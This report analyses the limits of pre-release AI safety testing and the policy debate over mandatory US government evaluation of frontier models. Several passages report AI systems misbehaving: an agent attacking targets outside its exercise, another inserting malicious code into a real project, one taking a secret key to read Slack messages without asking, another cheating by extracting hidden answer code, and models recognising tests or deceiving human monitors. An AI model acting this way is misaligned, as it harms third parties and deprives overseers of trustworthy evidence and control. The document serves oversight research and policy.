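Trials in skilled red-teaming are also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has tried one line of attack rather than 100. Kaur would count a second trial only if someone, such as a different expert, started again from the beginning.

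Developers' published figures use different units, so they are hard to combine. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had 30 attempts to solve. Google counted a challenge as solved if its model succeeded at least once in five to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A zero therefore means something different for each developer. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical limits on a multi-step agent's chance of finishing a task rest on assumptions that audits do not check.

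### Weak elicitation

A failure rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs, a thirtyfold reduction.

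The main worry in testing for dangerous abilities is missing some of what the model can do. For this reason, OpenAI describes its own capability tests as a lower bound, as AISI did with its results on its hardest network.

A model's refusals can hide how much it knows. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and OpenAI compares the score with an expert level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal was counted as correct. The true figure is probably in between, since Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. A tester with only the raw score would have placed Astra well below the experts, perhaps mistakenly. Developers can reduce this problem by giving testers a version that refuses less, as OpenAI did for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

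Testers can also check their skill by trying their method on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds nine times in ten against such a model, but gives a false alarm one time in ten against a model without the ability. If the campaign then finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the new model has the ability fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. A small skilled team can therefore be more useful than a large question bank. Kaur notes that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how well their methods work on them.

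Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, the public set of browser flaws that CAISI used to test Kimi K3, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled. The attack worked, but it was weaker evidence that Astra could exploit an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

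### Models that recognise a test

A test of conduct is useful only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial developer's family, the newest model scored highest. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising one changes their behaviour.

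Outside testers have already found results hard to interpret for this reason. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

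More realistic tests help, up to a point. AISI built a simulation in which models worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks in this simulation from AISI's own real coding sessions. They could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, probably because such situations are inherently unusual. AISI found no sabotage by a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but cautioned that a model might hold back until it was confident nobody would catch it.

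Models can also behave worse because they think a situation is a test. In the July incident during AISI's own cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while describing the person who ran the project as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a closed simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real. With enough of them, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

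AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because the model recognised the simulation too often. AISI advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model labels the situation as unreal. That advice is sensible because in July a model mistook a real situation for an unreal one and acted on the mistake. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is in a test.

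### Short access and later changes

Apollo had three days to test Astra, with high-volume access for two of them. AISI said limited time made some of its analysis of the same model less thorough, and it could not complete some of its planned tests with agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received two early versions, two days apart, and said it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that CAISI and private testers also get too little time. The 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra.

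Extra days are most valuable for long tasks, where each trial can take many hours. Cost also limits the number of trials. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, or a twentieth of CAISI's annual budget by the lower estimate. No testing body is likely to pay that for every task it cares about, so evidence about rare failures of long-running agents will remain limited.

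A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September and on 29 September added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one request at a time, and a review of the model at launch might not have covered it. An old result can understate the risk if the model has since gained new tools, or overstate it if new safeguards have been added.

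### Agents judged by their final answer

Many tests of agents check only whether the agent completed the task, so they can miss cheating or harm done along the way.

In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended mostly on how it scored these cases:

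| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three figures a reliable measurement. If it had checked only the final answers, it would have reported the highest one without knowing anything was wrong.

An agent can also solve the assigned problem honestly and still do something unacceptable in the process. OpenAI used Astra and simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. Its monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. A tester who checked only the explanation of the duplicate notifications would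 have missed this.

To catch such cases, testers need the full record of what an agent did, and preferably its written reasoning. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. In AISI's recreation of the July incident, six of the seven tested models frequently went ahead with an attack that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people.

### Models used only inside the company

A test just before public release comes too late to address risks from the developer's earlier internal use of the model. If a developer finished a model in January, began using it internally and released it on 1 July, a 30-day review ending at release would begin in June, after the model had been in use for about five months.

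Companies do use unreleased models in this way. In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), staff used both models heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. An undetected fault in such a model could introduce errors into its successors' code or training data before any government tester has seen the model.

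On 24 November 2026 Axios published a broader account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises it. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, which reportedly concealed their reasoning and gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the public models were no longer a good guide to what the companies' unreleased models could do.

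Axios's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their descriptions of particular models. But Anthropic did not dispute the central concern, and a spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had not found reliable technical ways to control the models during internal testing. The Hugging Face attack had already shown that a model could harm outsiders before anyone decided to sell it.

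A rule that applies only at release could also leave some of the most important models without a government test. Developers are more likely to keep a model internal if it looks dangerous, so officials are less likely to test the models that look most dangerous.

### Ways to improve a test

Earlier access would address this. OpenAI reports that it now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use Astra-based models, and that it limits use of the models for an initial period afterwards. Outside testers could evaluate models at the same stage. They would still need to test the final version, because later training can change a model's abilities and behavior.

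METR has tried a schedule that isn't tied to releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risk from agents inside each company rather than from a single product. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned models, repeating such assessments regularly is much more promising than testing each model once at release. METR was describing its own work to its supporters, but the argument is sound for any model that a company uses long before release or never releases.

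Longer access is most useful when testers can see more than the model's answers. Training records could show whether the test questions were in the training data, which would help explain a suspiciously high score. They could also show whether the developer had penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, which might teach it to hide them. METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's practice of not training against that reasoning and by the incidents OpenAI had shared, but said that an ordinary test before release could not establish whether future models were behaving better or getting better at avoiding detection. AISI likewise said that explaining the gap between what Mythos 5 said and did would require details of its training.

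Access to a model's internal workings could also help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of six models. Testers could use this method to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, even if its output does not mention it.

Some failures are so rare that only wide use will reveal them. OpenAI flagged serious behaviour in 0.063% of replayed tasks. At that rate, the behaviour would have about a 17% chance of appearing in 300 trials, but would occur about 630 times in a million tasks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in medicine, where some side effects appear only after a drug is on the market. Drug companies therefore keep collecting reports after approval. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic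 reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Testing after release has to repeat the earlier tests whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's tool use for signs of misaligned behaviour. Testing and monitoring after release work best for failures that a company can notice and correct. They are a poor defence against a failure that could kill many people the first time it happens, or against faults in an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

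Published methods let outsiders judge how far to trust a clean result or a comparison between models. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for similarity between test questions. Li and colleagues found that changing the model used to produce the sample conversations could change which models appeared best at recognising tests.

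Readers of a test report also need to know who controlled its contents. OpenAI had the right to review METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government testing body could avoid some of this doubt by publishing the model version, the length and type of access, the number of independent trials, and its methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. It could still keep the test questions private.

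## Arguments for and against mandatory government testing

Testing can reveal dangers in a frontier model before customers find them, even if it cannot prove the model safe, so its limits do not settle whether the government should require it. A requirement could give officials the right to examine a model, the power to stop its release, or both. Many arguments for mandatory testing support only the right to examine, while most objections are to the power to stop a release.

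In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the government to have both powers, so that a model that fails its review stays off the market. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2026) opposes requiring government permission and would instead give CAISI more money for voluntary tests.

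### The case for a requirement

Supporters argue first that AI can harm those who never chose to use it, such as a hospital whose network an AI agent attacks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP in December 2026 that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Sexton makes a narrower claim, that models could help people build biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, and accepts that catastrophic harm is still theoretical. Castro agrees that the cyber risk is real but blames much of it on insecure code and outdated systems, which criminals already exploit without AI. That is true, but a hospital cannot replace its old systems before the next model is released. A better reply to supporters is that the best-known attacks of 2026 happened during companies' internal tests and research, so they support closer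 oversight of developers in general more than a check at launch.

The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it judges its own work and earns money from the release. Senator Elizabeth Warren says tech billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, blames a race among developers for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies do sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have somebody independent check the work, but the checker need not be the government. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that banks and public companies already use outside auditors because management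 should not be the only judge of its own controls.

The argument for using government testers in particular is that only they have certain classified knowledge of weapons and networks. Representative Gottheimer makes this argument for his bill, and OpenAI accepted the premise in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) agrees that the knowledge exists but doubts that testers can easily use it. CAISI's staff would need clearances, and agencies outside the Commerce Department would need channels for sending them secret data. Khan thinks arranging this could be harder than gathering the intelligence. Classified knowledge also helps answer only some questions. Testers can use it to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a real weapon, but not whether the model deceives its developer, which the companies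 know more about than the government.

Early notice, another of Sexton's aims, would let defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the public does, as Project Glasswing's partners did. But a law could require notice and early access for defenders without a government test. The test would add a check on what the developer says about the coming model. Neither early notice nor testing helps much if defenders cannot fix flaws fast enough, as the backlog from Glasswing showed.

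Finally, voluntary access can end. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes today's access as discretionary, subject to a nondisclosure agreement and negotiated one release at a time. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Castro replies that the major developers have generally not objected to testing. The best evidence that voluntary access can end is that Britain's AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

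The US government has been at least as unpredictable as the companies. Sexton argues that the White House already has an effective veto over releases, as the June export-control letter showed, and that a statute would replace improvised decisions with rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, has come to partly share this view of the problem. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to mandate vetting, and they proposed a voluntary system. By late June, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball was calling the supposedly voluntary tests an involuntary approval regime in which nobody knew what a laboratory had to do to get a model cleared.

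These claims make a good case for guaranteed access. The case for letting officials block releases also requires that they judge a model's danger better than its developer does, often enough to justify wrongly delaying some releases.

### Delay, competition and staff

Developers often release new models within months of each other, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, according to Castro. Sexton acknowledges the danger of slow agencies and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

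No leading proposal would take nearly that long. Gottheimer's bill allows 30 days with one possible extension, and the plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July allows at most 30 days. A fixed wait would delay each release without necessarily slowing research on the next model. If a company finishes a model every ten weeks and each one waits 30 days, customers still get a new model every ten weeks, but each arrives a month late. The company loses a month of sales and user feedback.

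A month's delay matters in competition with China because AISI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by four to six months. A 30-day wait would reduce that lead by between a sixth and a quarter in the products people can buy, but not in what laboratories can build. China's own reviews often take longer than 30 days and have not stopped its developers from competing. The risk of losing ground to China is a much stronger objection to a review with no deadline.

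Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI did not finish testing by the deadline. Khan objects that this would weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Gottheimer's bill combines the two approaches, letting a developer go ahead if the NSA misses its final deadline.

How often testers would miss deadlines depends on how many skilled people the government can hire. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource, and most of it is in private companies. Khan expects that, on a budget of about $100 million a year, CAISI would spend more on experts' pay and secure computing facilities than on ordinary computing time, because running a finished model is far cheaper than training one. Special hiring powers would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap with private companies. Many recruits would also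 come from the companies they were to test, so Khan wants rules on recusal and waiting periods for people moving between those companies and the government. A blanket ban on former company employees would go too far because it would exclude people with the experience a testing office needs, such as Collin Burns, who lost the CAISI directorship because of having worked at Anthropic.

A well-funded office might be able to manage the testing workload. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a major model every ten weeks, the government would receive about 26 a year, and with 30-day reviews it would be testing about two at a time. The workload would grow if the law also covered minor updates and internal models.

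### Political misuse and false assurance

Castro mainly objects that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission to sell its product. With a general licensing power, for example, the government could have held up all of Anthropic's new models during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Sexton shares the worry and uses it to argue for a statute. In the memo, Sexton asks why the government took Fable 5 offline but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. The difference in treatment is weak evidence of bias, because Sexton's source compares the two models as coding agents, and models equally good at ordinary programming may differ in their ability to attack computer systems. But the government never explained its decision, so outsiders cannot rule out favouritism.

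A statute could limit the power in several ways. Anthropic (2026), in the policy framework it published in June, listed some options:

- The agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of serious risk, and not on its own view of the danger.
- It would have to ask a court for a remedy. In an emergency it could act at once, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it.
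- It would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could get a rapid review by a judge.

These limits would make a political refusal easier to challenge than an informal request from the White House. But they would not stop officials from investigating one company harder than another, and the power would pass to every later administration. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh are pessimistic about relying on an independent agency. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is one reason they would have private auditors do the testing.

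Critics also fear that a government test would create false confidence. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is unsettled and that a certificate soon becomes outdated as a model changes. They propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and saying plainly that early results deserve only provisional confidence.

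Sacks's word is too strong, because a successful attack in a test is solid evidence even if the science is young. False confidence comes mainly from how officials present a result. A hospital that sees a "government approved" label may relax its own precautions. A report that lists what the testers tried, what they found and what they had no time to check gives the hospital less reason to relax them.

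### Large firms, foreign models and secrets

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. Stanciuc noticed that OpenAI's September requests to Congress were for things a rich lab already does, while a smaller lab would have to build a department to do them.

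A high threshold addresses much of this objection, because few start-ups come close to the revenue or research spending that would bring a developer under Anthropic's proposal. Khan replies that a start-up that grew large enough would then face a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. Congress could reduce that cost by paying for the government's tests.

Stopping the large companies from shaping the tests would be harder. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, partly using data the developers supply. An apparently neutral law could then rest on the industry's idea of what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say.

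An American law would also leave many models untested. Castro argues that people could still download foreign open-weight models, and compares testing rules to limits on encryption, which burden mainstream American providers without stopping determined criminals. Congress could require foreign companies to pass a test before selling a service in the United States, but could not realistically keep published weights out of the country. MeriTalk reports that another Gottheimer bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That would protect federal agencies, but attackers could still use the models.

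This gap limits what testing can achieve, but testing would still be useful. The most capable models are American, so testing them would give defenders some months of warning before similar foreign models appear. The argument for testing before release is stronger for American open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot recall open-weight models after release.

Mandatory testing could also expose companies' secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Anthropic proposes that outside testers meet security standards matched to the sensitivity of their access, and that the law forbid them to copy or disclose confidential information. Testers can also do much of their work while the weights stay on the company's servers. Requiring developers to hand over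 weights and training data, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would, carries a much greater risk of theft.

The free-speech objection is that AI models are information products, more like publications than medicines. Castro points out that American law has long rejected government approval before publication and instead punishes fraud, defamation and similar harms afterwards. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The argument is strong against a review of a chatbot's political answers, but much weaker against a test of whether an agent can break into a server, because breaking in is an action rather than speech. Tests for biological weapons risks fall in between, because the dangerous output may be written instructions. A law that required testing but did not let officials block a release would avoid most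 of the problem, though a requirement to publish the findings could be challenged as compelled speech.

### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and cars

Sexton argues for mandatory vetting by saying that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but this is wrong about cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while the government sets the safety standards, crash-tests some models and can order recalls. Garcia and Siegel Singh more carefully say that credible crash-test results depend on independent evaluation, but a car doesn't need a good result to be sold.

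| Product | Who produces the safety evidence | Who must approve it before sale | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company, through clinical trials | FDA | A rule that developers must prove a model safe |
| Airliners | The manufacturer, under FAA supervision | FAA | The American AI Security Act |
| Cars | The manufacturer, with later government crash tests | Nobody outside the company | OpenAI's blueprint |

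The White House briefly considered regulating AI models like drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said it was studying an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe", much as the FDA requires of medicines. Castro objects that a drug is a physical substance that enters the body. A more important difference is that a clinical trial can recruit patients like those who will later take the drug, whereas an AI model faces attackers who search for the one request that gets past its safeguards. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, while a developer may soon give its model new tools. The comparison works better once the products are on the market, since both need continued monitoring for rare harms.

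SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the government should be able to block a dangerous model just as it stops an unsafe aeroplane from taking off. The comparison works well for closed models, because a company can switch one off much as a regulator can ground a fleet. It fails on the state of the science, because AI testers lack the decades of investigated accidents and agreed standards that aviation engineers have. Aviation also shows the risk of regulators depending on companies for expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people.

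Current American practice most resembles the system for cars, since AI developers do most of the testing and decide for themselves when to release. But car makers certify their vehicles against detailed federal standards that specify the test and the required result, while AI developers mostly write their own standards. Anyone who wants to regulate AI like cars would therefore have to start by writing federal standards. Another difference is that a manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published.

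### What the leading companies propose

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in the summer of 2026 that frontier models should face outside scrutiny before release.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Proposal | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 June | Mandatory CAISI evaluation, once CAISI has the staff and expertise | No |
| Anthropic | 10 June | Mandatory company tests and regular independent evaluation | Yes, by one of several routes |
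| Google DeepMind | 14 July | Review by an industry-funded standards body, voluntary at first | Eventually |

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI recommend precautions and that the developer publish the findings and its response. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI also asked Congress in September for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. The word "gate" suggests that a model could fail, so this may be stricter than OpenAI's position in June, but Stanciuc does not say who would decide whether a model passes.

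Axios described Amodei as wanting a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Anthropic's published framework is more cautious. It says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers a range of options and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach. The draft bill that the company later shared with Congress would let a judge decide whether to block a release.

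Hassabis modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal by 17 July.

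The companies' support is fairly good evidence that they could tolerate a testing law, but only weak evidence that their smaller rivals could. In return, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposals.

### External audits and the clearinghouse

In September 2026, all six companies that signed the White House accord accepted the idea of an external auditor. The weakness is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the firms whose products they rated.

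The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. An auditor could then criticise a developer with less worry about losing future work from it. However, a company that disliked the system might not opt in unless Congress also made audits compulsory.

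Other proposals include similar protections. Anthropic suggests that an agency rate auditors on the quality of their reasoning and assign the best ones at random. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that define "safe". They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access, including access to internal models, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

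Ball proposes that government-certified auditors check whether each laboratory follows its own published safety framework, instead of approving individual models. These audits could cover risks from a laboratory's internal use of its models, which a review at release misses. But a laboratory that set itself low standards could still pass.

Khan questions the need for a private system. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up and would not depend on the companies for money. Private auditors are less exposed to White House pressure, while government testers can use classified information more easily. It would make sense for government testers to examine cyber and weapons capabilities and for private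 auditors to check a company's controls throughout the year.

### Liability, disclosure and tests without a veto

Pascal wants strong legal liability as well as regulation. If victims can sue, developers have a reason to look for dangers that officials haven't thought of, and no agency has to predict which model will cause harm. Liability works best for ordinary losses with a clear cause, such as the cost of repairing a computer system after an AI agent breaks into it. It is less effective at deterring catastrophes, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Victims would also have to show which model an attacker had used.

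OpenAI's blueprint preserves accountability for "severe harms" but, as Khan points out, does not define them or specify how careful a developer must be. It also leaves open whether following the testing rules would protect a developer in court. Anthropic's framework rules out such protection.

Disclosure is the easiest alternative to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that modest state rules modelled on existing industry practice had become law while stricter ones had failed. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could put into effect soonest, because companies and states have already produced usable templates. But disclosure alone lets developers write their own frameworks, report on their own performance and decide what to leave out. Khan would have companies file an unredacted copy with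 a regulator, who could check the omissions.

Mandatory testing without a government veto over release goes further, because officials would produce their own evidence. Khan calls OpenAI's version "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A developer that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers and insurers, and perhaps later to a jury. Officials could embarrass a company they disliked, but they could not keep its product off the market. This answers most of the objections about delay, politics and speech.

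Relying on lawsuits after the fact fails when a single release could cause an irreversible disaster, such as a pandemic. The case for a power to block releases therefore rests mainly on extreme risks, which favours a narrow emergency power over routine approval of every model. Sexton would go further, objecting in the memo that the FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders but never requires anyone to ask, before release, whether a model should reach the public at all.

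### Public opinion

Americans favour mandatory testing by wide margins in polls, although several of the pollsters have a stake in the answer. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June for the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 65% favoured required government review before release and 22% favoured voluntary review. Support for required review was 70% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans.

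The wording of the question affected support somewhat. When AIPI's poll described the existing government tests and gave arguments on both sides, including the risk of slowing American AI, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. A University of Maryland survey that also presented both sides found 79% in favour of a compulsory government test, but it asked about programs that make decisions, not frontier models.

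Support extends to letting the federal government stop the release of a system found to pose a risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 80% of 1,690 adults polled on 18 and 19 June would allow this. The question assumed that the risk had already been found, but finding it is the hard part in practice.

A large majority of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, according to a Quinnipiac University poll published around 30 September and covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the poll, said 86% would do so even if the standards slowed development. It also said 81% would put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, while 69% thought it important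 to keep competing with China. Many people evidently want both safety and competitiveness, but the published figures do not show how long a delay they would accept.

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government's ability to oversee AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A CBS News poll found that most Americans also doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Voters who want mandatory testing may therefore not trust the results unless the testers are visibly independent of both the companies and the White House.
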